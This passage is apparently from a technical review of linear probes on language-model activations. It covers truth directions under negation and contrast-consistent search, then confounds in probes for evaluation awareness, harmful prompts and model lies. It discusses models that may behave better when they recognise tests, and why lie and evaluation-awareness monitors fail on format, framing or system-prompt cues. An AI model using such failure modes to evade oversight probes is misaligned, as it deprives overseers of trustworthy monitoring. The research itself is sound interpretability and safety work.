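The ranges cover the three layers. Five of the six scores on negated statements were below 50%, although about half of those statements were true. For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann trained the probes on the affirmative version of every test statement, along with labelled negations from the other topic. The probe tested on negated facts, for example, was trained on all the facts and 550 negated statements about companies, and still did little better than guessing.

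They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in even slightly different ones. They thought adding more negations to the training data would probably help, but doubted that labelled examples could ever rule out every such feature.

### Training on opposites

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) suggests that the feature may be "close association". A closely associated pair, such as Beijing and China, makes an affirmative statement about cities true and a negated one false, so a probe that tracked association would label negated statements backwards. If the training data include both kinds of statement, association no longer predicts the label, and the probe has to rely on a different feature.

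"The Geometry of Truth" trained probes on Llama-2 models with statements about cities, and adding negated copies of those statements raised average accuracy on the paper's other datasets. Most of the gain came on negated translations ("The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'"), so it might only show that probes handle "not" better after training on it. The number comparisons are better evidence of a broader benefit, because adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also raised accuracy on other datasets, although neither set contains "not" or resembles those datasets.

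### Truth or probability

Text probability is a more serious confound than association, because language models learn to predict text and their activations are bound to reflect how expected a text is. Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between the truth of affirmative statements and the log probability Llama-2-70B gave them was r = 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for translations. For negated statements, the correlation was −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model's most probable country is still France, which makes the statement false.

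Marks and Tegmark tested this alternative explanation with a dataset called "likely", which contains 10,000 passages of nonfactual text written by LLaMA-13B. Each passage ends in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. A probe trained to tell these endings apart learns about probability without seeing any truth labels. Such probes did well on affirmative translations, where probability and truth nearly coincide, but worse than chance on some other sets, especially those where the two diverge. Probes trained on true and false statements generalised much better, so they were detecting more than probability.

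The evidence that models use these directions is less clear. Marks and Tegmark added a probe's direction to the activations of false translations and measured how far the model moved towards answering "TRUE". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model became as confident as it is for true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction computed from affirmative cities scored 0.77, and one from affirmative and negated cities scored 0.85. The direction from the "likely" dataset scored almost as high, at 0.70, although it does not classify truth reliably. The test statements were all affirmative translations, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, so the experiment could barely separate the effects of the two. Negated translations would have been a better test. Adding opposite statements increased the effect for cities but cut it from 0.71 to 0.26 for number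 comparisons, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain.

### Two truth directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, accounted for the failures with two directions instead of one. They used six topics, each with affirmative and negated statements, and took activations from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B at the final full stop. They then approximated each activation as

activation = μ + t·G + t·s·P

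where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector μ is the average activation of the dataset. Each topic has separate affirmative and negated datasets, so μ absorbs both the subject matter and any general shift that "not" causes. G is the general truth direction, which points from false to true in both kinds of statement. P is the polarity-sensitive truth direction, which points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. Bürger and colleagues chose the G and P that made the squared error of this approximation as small as possible.

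When they fitted G and P without one topic and then classified that topic's statements, G was accurate on both affirmative and negated statements. P was accurate on the affirmative ones but misclassified almost all the negated ones. The same two-dimensional pattern appeared in Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B.

Despite what its name may suggest, P doesn't record whether a statement contains "not". It encodes whether the underlying fact holds, because the product t·s is +1 whenever the statement would be true with any "not" removed. For example, "Paris is not in France" is false (t = −1) and negated (s = −1), so t·s = +1, and Paris is in France. However, these data would look the same if P instead encoded how closely the terms in a statement, such as "Paris" and "France", are associated.

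### Why a probe inverts

The formula shows when training on affirmative statements will produce an inverted probe. Suppose the probe's direction w is the average activation of true statements minus that of false ones. Affirmative statements have s = +1, so the two averages are μ + G + P and μ − G − P. Their difference is 2(G + P). Only the direction matters, so we can drop the factor of 2 and write w = G + P.

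For negated statements, s = −1, and true and false statements lie at μ + (G − P) and μ − (G − P). How well the probe separates them depends on

w·(G − P) = (G + P)·(G − P) = |G|² − |P|²

The terms in G·P cancel, so the result doesn't depend on the angle between the two directions. If G is longer than P, the probe works on negated statements. If they are equally long, it performs at chance, and if P is longer, its predictions are reversed.

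For example, let G = (1, 0) and P = (0, 2), so |G| = 1 and |P| = 2. Then w = (1, 2), and the separation is 1 − 4 = −3.

| Statement | True? | Position (μ removed) | Score, trained on affirmatives | Score, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain. | no | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain. | yes | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France. | no | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

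The first probe classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. If the training data instead contains equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the true ones average (1, 0), halfway between (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the false ones average (−1, 0). The difference between these averages points exactly along G, and a probe along this direction classifies all four statements correctly.

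A few negations aren't enough for this. If a share q of the training statements is affirmative, and true and false are equally common in both kinds, the probe's direction is w = G + (2q − 1)P. When G and P are perpendicular, as here, the separation of negated statements is |G|² − (2q − 1)|P|². In the example this is 1 − 4(2q − 1), which is negative whenever more than 62.5% of the training statements are affirmative. The 550 negations that Levinstein and Herrmann added were only about 3% of their training data, which may partly explain why they helped so little. It can't be the full explanation, because those probes were small neural networks and the formula describes a difference of averages.

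Logistic regression behaves similarly. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the difference between the class averages, corrected for noise, when data is unlimited and both classes have the same Gaussian noise. If negated statements also have this noise, the same rule applies, but with the lengths of G and P measured relative to the noise along each.

### The model, the layer and the training stage

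Whether a probe inverts therefore depends on the relative size of G and P, which can differ between models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argued that Levinstein and Herrmann had attributed to the probe an inconsistency that was in the model. They trained four kinds of probe in eight Llama models on affirmative statements about six topics, then tested them on negated versions of the same statements.

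| Model | Topics (of 6) on which probes generalised to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the kind of probe made almost no difference, which supports the view that the model matters more than the probe. Bao and colleagues also replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random ones. The AUROC of probes for true statements about animals then fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes weren't creating the truth direction themselves.

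However, their criterion for success was generous. A topic counted if its AUROC was above 0.5, which in the formula requires only that G be slightly longer than P. Probes also don't always do better on more capable models. In Garg's re-analysis of transfers from plain to negated statements about cities, the probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 did far worse than the one on the 13-billion-parameter model.

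Bao and colleagues probed each model at a single layer, and the choice of layer matters a great deal. Marks and Tegmark had already seen signs of this in Llama-2-13B. In early layers, the axis separating true from false statements about cities pointed in opposite directions for affirmative and negated statements. The two axes were at right angles in deeper layers and aligned in still later ones.

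Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured the change across all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10 and began to generalise well only in the middle layers. At layer 7, P accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 G had overtaken P.

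These shares fit the derivation. With balanced labels, the variance along each direction is proportional to its squared length, so at layer 7 P was about √(0.38/0.1) ≈ 1.9 times as long as G, nearly the ratio in the worked example. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues analysed in a closely related model, the two were about equal. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern is a stage in the model's processing and not a universal property of how models represent truth. An AUROC near 0 on the negated statements means the early probes were detecting whether the city is in the country, before the model had combined that with "not". Poulis and colleagues describe these probes as capturing sentence polarity, but a probe that only detected "not" would be at chance within the negated statements.

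This complicates the argument about capability. If P dominates in early layers and G in late ones, a model may fail the test at one layer and pass it at another. In a weaker model, the change from P to G might come later or never, and testing a single layer can't distinguish these cases.

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, can also change the result. In November 2026, Laubrock repeated the analysis with negated statements about cities. In two base models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, probes trained on affirmative statements tended to score false negated statements as more true than true ones, with sensitivities equivalent to AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations, newly trained probes scored about 0.69 and 0.98. The direction learned from affirmative statements therefore did not reflect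 negation in these base models, and fine-tuning corrected this, though only partly in OLMo 2.

The base models nevertheless contained the information. Probes trained on negated statements separated true from false perfectly, both before and after fine-tuning. But both base models themselves answered "False" almost every time, and when Laubrock ranked the statements by how strongly the model preferred "True", Apertus mostly placed false statements above true ones. Fine-tuning corrected the answers. Two other base models, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, judged the negated statements perfectly without fine-tuning.

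Laubrock also traced the improvement by copying activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model. In OLMo 2, copying only the statement's activations at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement in the answers. The result was similar when the statement came before the question, so fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement even before it processes the question. In Apertus, copying the statement's activations transferred at most 23% of the improvement, and most of the rest was in the activations for the words after the statement, which cue the answer. An inverted probe in a base model can therefore reflect a problem either in how the model encodes negation or in how it passes the result to later words.

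### Contrast-consistent search

All these probes need labeled statements. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), needs no labels because it uses negation as the training signal. It turns each question into two texts, one with the answer "Yes" and one with the answer "No", and exactly one of them is correct. Marks and Tegmark instead paired each statement with its negation.

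CCS computes the activations for both texts. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts, so that the answer word alone can't separate them. A linear probe then turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, called p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

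loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two numbers add up to 1, as they should if one text is true and the other false. The second is small when at least one number is near 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0 + 0.01, while scores of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0 + 0.25. Scores of 0.9 and 0.8, which would mean both texts are true, have a loss of 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13. To score a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. If p⁺ and p⁻ add up to 1, swapping them leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS can find an axis without showing which end is true.

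In principle, pairing statements with their negations protects CCS from inversion. In the notation above, "Paris is in France" lies at G + P and "Paris is not in France" at −G + P. Both share the same P part because the underlying fact is the same, so a probe along P gives both texts the same score and can't reach a low loss. The G part has opposite signs in the two texts, which the loss rewards.

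But it rewards any other feature that behaves the same way. As *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains, CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, which is their wording, but the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge. If every question came with somebody's opinion about the answer, exactly one text in each pair would agree with that opinion, and CCS could detect this agreement instead of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann also tested CCS and reported that it failed to generalise in basic ways.

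Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, developed tests of whether a CCS probe treats opposite statements consistently. They used pairs of a harmful and a safe claim about the same topic, in 16 models. In some pairs one claim was the negation of the other, and in others the two had separate wordings. Adding "Yes" and "No" to both claims gives four scores: a for safe-Yes, b for safe-No, c for harmful-Yes and d for harmful-No. The contradiction index is

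CI = a·c + b·d

It is high when the scores endorse both claims or reject both. In one of their examples, a = 0.85 and c = 0.88, with b = 0.15 and d = 0.12, so CI = 0.748 + 0.018 = 0.77. In another, a = 0.92 and c = 0.14, with b = 0.08 and d = 0.86, and CI is 0.20. If every score is 0.5, CI is 0.5. The second measure is polar consistency:

PC = ½[(a − d)² + (b − c)²] × sign(a − c) × sign(d − b)

The squared part is near 0 when accepting the safe claim goes with rejecting the harmful one, and the signs are meant to make PC negative when the scores contradict each other, but they don't always do so. If each claim's "Yes" and "No" scores add up to 1, as CCS is designed to make them, then d − b equals a − c, and PC can't be negative. The contradictory example above has a PC of +0.53. A PC near 0 is ambiguous because it also occurs when all four scores are 0.5. It is therefore safer to read PC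 together with CI and the probe's accuracy.

Sadiekh and colleagues added a control that would be useful for any probe tested on negation. They replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which keeps an extra word in the same place but removes the negation. Scores got worse only in models whose representations had separated the claims consistently, which suggests that negation had contributed little to the other models' scores. A drop in scores shows that "not" mattered, but the word could still have acted as a cue for safe claims, and ruling that out would require a crossed design.

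### Other ways to negate

Nearly all of these truth tests negate statements with "not", but English has many other negation cues. Tan and Blanco collected 214 from existing lists and divided them into single words ("not", "never", "without"), affixes ("unable", "careless") and multi-word expressions ("no longer", "rather than"). In their sample of Wikipedia sentences, "not" made up 42% of the single-word negations. The most common of the 167 affixal cues, "unable", made up only 10% of the affixal negations.

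Their experiments suggest that models learn different things from each type of negation cue. They trained models further on predicting whether the next sentence in a text would contain a negation, using one type of cue at a time, and then measured accuracy on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages with negations. BERT-large's accuracy rose from 46.8% to 50.1% after training with affixal cues, to 48.9% with multi-word cues and to 48.3% with single-word cues. The differences are small, and the experiments tested comprehension rather than probes. Still, a probe that handles "The bridge is not finished" might fail on "The bridge is unfinished", and including both forms in the test set would be an easy way to check.

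The check works only if both forms contradict the same statement. "Not divisible" and "indivisible" both contradict "divisible", but "not happy" is broader than "unhappy" because it also covers people who are neither happy nor unhappy. The same problem arises in bias tests built on adjectives. The earlier statements about the number seven avoid it because every whole number is either odd or even.

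### What passing the test establishes

A probe that passes uses information that combines "not" with the fact it applies to. This rules out close association and text probability as the main explanation, since both give the wrong answer on negated statements. It doesn't rule out other features that change along with truth when "not" is added. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Most people believe that Paris is in France and would reject the claim that it isn't, so a probe for common belief would pass every negation test on such facts. Distinguishing truth from common belief requires statements that most people get wrong.

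A probe that works on negated statements may still fail on other operations. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on single facts about cities also worked on negated statements and on two facts joined by "and", but did much worse on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained directly on the counting statements reached an AUROC of about 0.82, so some information about their truth was present, in a different direction. The lists also made these statements longer, and Poulis and colleagues can't rule out an effect of length. Even putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it changed the truth direction. For simple facts, the new direction was almost perpendicular to the original.

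The test also assumes that false is simply the opposite of true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) examined this by finding separate directions for "is true" and "is false" in 16 models. Exact opposites would have a cosine similarity of −1, but the similarity was closer to zero than that for every kind of probe, and the probes that generalised better gave less opposed directions. A low score on a single truth axis may therefore mean that the model represents a statement as false, or only that the model doesn't represent it as true. Negating a true statement always produces a false one, so a negation test never includes statements that are neither.

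## Separating prompt format and trigger words from meaning in safety probes

Adding "not" to a simple statement reverses its truth, but no comparable word turns a harmful request into a harmless one, a lie into an honest answer, or a test question into a real user's message. Researchers usually train probes for these properties on texts that differ in many ways. For example, the harmful requests may come from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, or the test questions may have answer options that the users' messages lack.

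Researchers have used three designs to separate wording from meaning. They vary format and meaning independently, replace a text's content while keeping its structure, or build a test set in which the confound predicts the opposite of the correct label.

### Crossing format with purpose

If a model can tell a test from ordinary use and behaves better during tests, safety tests will make it look safer than it is. Several groups have therefore trained probes to separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts, which are messages from ordinary users. The evaluation prompts usually come from benchmarks and the deployment prompts from chat logs, so a probe can succeed by recognising the layout of a multiple-choice question. Sahoo and colleagues encountered the same problem when studying types of reasoning.

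Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, added the missing combinations. The procedure was:

1. Take the usual two classes. The evaluation prompts came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which are benchmarks of knowledge, science and arithmetic. The deployment prompts were the opening messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of chats between users and chatbots.
2. Match their lengths. The median was 248 characters for the benchmark questions and 113 for the chat messages. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew an equal number of chat messages for each bin, which left 1,076 prompts in each class.
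3. Put deployment prompts into benchmark format. The language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote users' requests as multiple-choice questions or word problems, with instructions to keep the task and not to mention a test. Requests that suited neither format stayed out.
4. Add evaluation prompts in casual format. These were the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.
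5. Train a probe on the usual two classes and test it on the two new groups.

The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the share of each group that a probe classified as evaluation, using activations from layer 24.

| Prompts | Source | Probe trained on the usual two classes | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
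| Evaluation, casual format | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Deployment, casual format | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The standard probe's results were very close to the 100%, 0%, 100% and 0% that a detector of benchmark format would produce. The content of the users' requests can't explain the 94.5%, because the probe classified none of the original chat messages as evaluation. Formal language can't explain it either, because the share stayed at about 0% when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the requests in an academic tone without the benchmark layout. The result was almost the same at every layer Devbunova reports, from 8 to 31.

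Rewrites need checking, because the rewriting model can add cues that hide a confound or create one. Some of the rewritten questions contained a filled-in answer. The probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation with those answers left in, but 94–95% after Devbunova removed them.

Whether the 94.5% counts as an error depends on what the probe is supposed to detect. Devbunova labels prompts by their source, but a user's request with four answer options looks like a test question to any reader. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a grading rubric that distinguishes two inferences in a model's written reasoning, that a question resembles a test or benchmark item and that someone is testing the model. The standard probe could accurately detect the first without providing evidence of the second, which is what claims about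 evaluation awareness usually concern.

### What the repaired probe may have learned

The probe trained on all four groups did far better, and Devbunova concludes that it had learned the underlying context. That doesn't follow, because the groups still differ in source. Both deployment groups come from ShareGPT and neither evaluation group does. A probe that detected the subjects ShareGPT users ask about, or the style of MuTual's dialogues, would get the same scores. Devbunova tested the probe on a random fifth of the same data, so every source in the test set was also in the training set.

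The perfect score on MuTual makes this explanation more likely. Each MuTual prompt is a single opening line without the rest of the dialogue, which gives a model little reason to infer that it is being tested. Devbunova describes the group as an approximation. The lines are also shorter than the prompts in the other groups, because the length matching covered only the usual two classes.

High accuracy is also easy to reach for a geometric reason. If the average activations of four groups don't all lie in one plane, a linear boundary can separate any two of them from the other two. A probe could probably also learn to separate benchmark evaluation and casual deployment from the remaining two groups, although that division corresponds to no property of interest. Training a probe on this division would be a simple control. If it also reached 98%, the context probe's score would show only that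 the four datasets are easy to tell apart. A stricter test would use evaluation and deployment prompts from sources not used in training.

There is some direct evidence that models distinguish real benchmark questions from rewritten ones. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) reused Devbunova's prompts and decomposed the activations of Gemma-3-1B-Instruct into simpler components called features. One feature had an average activation of 12.3 on the real benchmark questions, 1.7 on the rewritten requests and 0.04 on the MuTual lines. A probe could use this feature to separate the real questions from the rewritten requests, but its near-zero activation on MuTual means it doesn't represent evaluation in general.

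Nayan and colleagues also asked 32 open-weight models to judge whether each of Devbunova's prompts came from an evaluation. The best of them reached an AUROC of only 0.622, and some models that had done well on ordinary chat transcripts fell to chance. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, for example, fell from 0.676 to 0.508. It judged most real benchmark questions correctly but almost none of the rewritten requests, so its answers followed the prompts' format.

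Probes did somewhat better than the models' own answers. In ten Gemma models, probes trained on a separate set of contrasting prompts reached AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75 on Devbunova's four groups. These probes could not have learned the quirks of ShareGPT or MuTual, so their scores are better evidence than the 98% and 100% above. However, each score comes from the layer that did best on the test data, and the averages over all layers were only 0.46 to 0.60. With format controlled, the results at best partly support the claim that probes can detect evaluation context.

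### Rewrites that leave the cue in place

Nayan and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which includes 400 prompts labelled as testing or deployment. When they altered these prompts, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's own accuracy at classifying them fell from 0.575 to as low as 0.338, while a probe trained on the original prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. They infer that the alterations disrupted the model's answers but not its internal representation.

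One alteration in that comparison added a request for a particular output format after each prompt, and the others added a statement before it that the assistant is undergoing testing. The original prompt was unchanged and still contained any surface cue that separated the classes, so a probe that had learned such a cue would also have kept its score.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, notes that the dataset's testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while its deployment prompts are real user requests. Surface form alone largely separates the two. Noël also built directions that carried no information about evaluation, and found that they still recovered a substantial part of the scores in two published studies. The usual scoring method makes this easier because it takes the score from the best layer and treats a reversed ranking as equal to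 a correct one.

Noël's main experiment varied the wording of prompts rather than their format. Test-awareness directions usually come from two sets of prompts, one that announces an evaluation and one that reads as ordinary use. Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, combined them into 36 pairs, and wrapped the same tasks in each. If the method measured a stable property of the model, the choice of pair would matter little.

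The choice of pair mattered more than the model did. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the score and model size was +0.94 with one pair and −0.82 with another, although both pairs used the same evaluation framing. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. A correlation over four models is normally too noisy to interpret, but the slope for a given pair was similar when Noël recomputed it on separate halves of the scoring prompts. Two published studies had disagreed about whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and both results fall within the range that Noël obtained by changing the framing.

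Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Noël also estimated a reliability coefficient, which is 1 when a measurement ranks models with perfect consistency and 0 when its ranking is arbitrary. With one pair of framings, the coefficient was 0.018. Adding unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while adding unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. Researchers who want to compare models should therefore test more framings and report the score for each.

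The directions also depended on the framing. Two directions computed from the same pair of framings on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while two from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.37. A component common to all the framings accounted for 27% of the variance, so they may share a representation of evaluation, but a direction computed from a single pair of prompts mostly reflects something other than evaluation.

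### Replacing the content and keeping the structure

Probes for harmful prompts have a similar problem with sources, but here researchers can change the meaning by replacing a few words. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined probes trained on the final-layer activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, the probes were right more than 98% of the time. A classifier using only n-grams scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%, so the probes had little room to improve on it. Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests had a clearer lead over text-only classifiers on some prompts.

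Wang and colleagues trained probes to separate the harmless instructions in Alpaca from the harmful questions in ForbiddenQuestions, but the probes missed most of the harmful prompts in a new dataset, HarmBench. The Llama-3.1-70B probe detected 0.5% of them, and the best of the seven models' probes detected 7.5%. Probes trained on another harmful dataset, BeaverTailsEval, detected between 10.5% and 30.5%.

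The probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions probably failed to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, so a shifted threshold alone is unlikely to explain their failures. In six of the seven models, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly, a set of harmless prompts, than of HarmBench, a set of harmful ones. The Llama-3.1-70B probe flagged 5.4% of Dolly, more than ten times the share of HarmBench that it flagged. The probes may have relied on sentence type. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and HarmBench consist mostly of instructions, so a probe that had learned to flag questions would miss most of HarmBench.

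To test directly whether the probes respond to structure, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in each prompt with harmless content while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should not flag these cleaned prompts. The probes' accuracy on the cleaned prompts was between 8% and 37%, so they wrongly flagged 63% to 92% as harmful.

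GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, changing their phrasing but keeping their harmless meaning. False alarms fell to between 0% and 17%. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with AdvBench, another set of harmful prompts, as the harmful class:

| Prompts | Share flagged as harmful |
|---|---|
| Harmful, original structure | 99.5% |
| Harmless, original structure | 79.4% |
| Harmless, paraphrased | 4.0% |

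Replacing the content lowered the share by 20 points and changing the phrasing lowered it by another 75, so structure had a much larger effect than content. The crossed design is incomplete because it lacks paraphrased harmful prompts, so the 4.0% could mean either that the probe recognises harmless requests once the misleading structure is gone or that it flags nothing without that structure. The HarmBench results point towards the second explanation.

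Cleaned test prompts should come only from originals that the probe didn't train on, because the probe may give a near-copy of a training example the same label as that example. Comparing the probe's scores for each original and its cleaned copy also makes the results easier to interpret. If every original scores higher than its copy but both score above the threshold, the probe does respond to harm, but its threshold is misplaced because of the prompts' structure.

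The cleaning removed trigger words along with the harmful content, so the effect of those words needs a separate test. XSTest contains harmless questions that include such words, and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of those questions.

### A reply from better generalisation

A probe trained on one harmful dataset can learn patterns specific to that dataset, and broader training works better. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, trained probes on a collection of 13 safety benchmarks, leaving one out each time, and measured how well the probe ranked harmful prompts from the held-out benchmark above a fixed pool of harmless ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC on HarmBench was 0.81. They then added a short instruction after each user's message asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign, and took the activations at the end of that instruction. The AUROC on HarmBench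 rose to 0.91.

The average gains were smaller, up to about 0.04, but the instruction helped in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. To find out why, David and Fomin compared several instructions of similar length. On Llama, an irrelevant fact about the ocean lowered the average by 0.001, while asking for a classification as "malicious" or "benign" raised it by 0.038. Asking for "A" or "B" instead, with neither label explained, raised it by 0.036. The words "malicious" and "benign" were therefore not needed as triggers for the gain.

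These results are evidence against the claim that harmful-prompt probes can't generalise, but the probes could still depend on surface form. Jailbreaks and other attacks often share phrasing across benchmarks, so a probe that had learned this phrasing would also transfer well. David and Fomin explicitly don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness. Testing it on cleaned copies of the prompts in each held-out benchmark would help show whether it does, because a probe with an AUROC of 0.91 against ordinary harmless messages might still do badly against harmless messages that look like attacks.

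### Reversing the correlation

In a fully reversed test set, the confound predicts the wrong label every time, so a probe that relies on it has an AUROC near 0.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, applied the method to eight lie detectors from earlier work. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as a default assistant with no incentive to lie. To obtain lies, they gave three models system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation, describing 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Each model answered 1,486 questions twice, once as the character and once as a helpful assistant.

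In the resulting data, every true answer follows the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and every false one follows a system prompt describing a character, so a probe could score perfectly from the system prompt alone. Several of the lie detectors were also trained on data in which the system prompt predicted the label. To remove this cue, von Klinski and colleagues placed both the true and false answers after the character's system prompt. As a further check, they placed both after the assistant's system prompt.

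The table shows AUROCs for five of the earlier probes and a new one, all on Llama 3.3 70B. The last column comes from a separate test in which the false answer is more probable than the true one.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's | Both after the assistant's | Likelihood reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
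| Instructions to be honest or untruthful (Zou) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt (Cundy) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| True and false statements in a chat (Marks/Bürger) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The Goldowsky-Dill and Cooney probes fell below chance when both answers followed the character's prompt. Losing the system-prompt cue can't be the main reason, because the cue is also missing when both answers follow the assistant's prompt, where both probes did well. The conditions also differ in which answer fits the prompt. After "You are a staunch flat-earther", a true answer is improbable and departs from the instructions, while after the assistant's prompt it is probable and follows them. These confounds don't explain the Zou probe's results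 on Llama, which show the opposite pattern, but on Gemma 3 that probe fell from 0.98 to 0.20 under the character's prompt.

As in Marks and Tegmark's affirmative statements, truth and probability were correlated in the original data, where the true answer had the higher probability in 83% of pairs. To reverse this, von Klinski and colleagues built a game in which each wrong answer earned a point. The model saw a series of rounds with mostly wrong answers, then a new question such as whether 11 is prime, and gave the wrong answer the higher probability in all 100 pairs. The Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.40, ranking answers slightly backwards, and the Zou and Cundy probes did only a little better than chance.

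A high score on this test is weaker evidence than a low one. In the published example, each question includes a line stating the correct answer, so the true answer always repeats a word from the prompt. A probe that detected this repetition would score 1.00 without tracking truth. Removing the line, or having it state a wrong answer half the time, would stop the repetition from identifying the true answer.

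Two further tests reversed properties other than surface form, namely whether the answer followed a formatting instruction and whether it agreed with a role-played character's private belief. On Llama, each of the earlier probes scored below chance on at least one of the three tests. On Gemma 4, the Cooney probe scored at least 0.99 on all three, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt, so some other confound must remain.

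### Repairing a lie detector

The new probe in the table is trained on the same kinds of simple statements as the Marks/Bürger probe, plus questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer. For example, the system prompt says always to answer "No", and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data contain both "Yes", labelled honest, and "No", labelled a lie. The true answer to these questions is improbable and disobeys the prompt, so neither likelihood nor obedience predicts the label across the whole training set. Adding negated statements when training a truth probe follows the same principle.

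Perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. The role-played answers are a better test because the training data contained no characters. On these answers, the new probe scored at least 0.90 on all three models, though on Gemma 3 it scored only 0.69 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books when both answers followed the character's prompt.

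Von Klinski and colleagues' step-by-step comparison shows that the new questions account for only part of the improvement. The original Marks/Bürger probe, which reads activations at the last token of a statement, scored 0.61 with both answers after the character's prompt. Reading activations at the marker that ends the model's turn instead raised the score to 0.90. In a later step, adding the forced wrong answers raised the score from 0.89 to 0.98, and the score on the formatting test from 0.11 to 1.00. A probe can therefore score poorly because of where it reads activations as well as because of what it learned.

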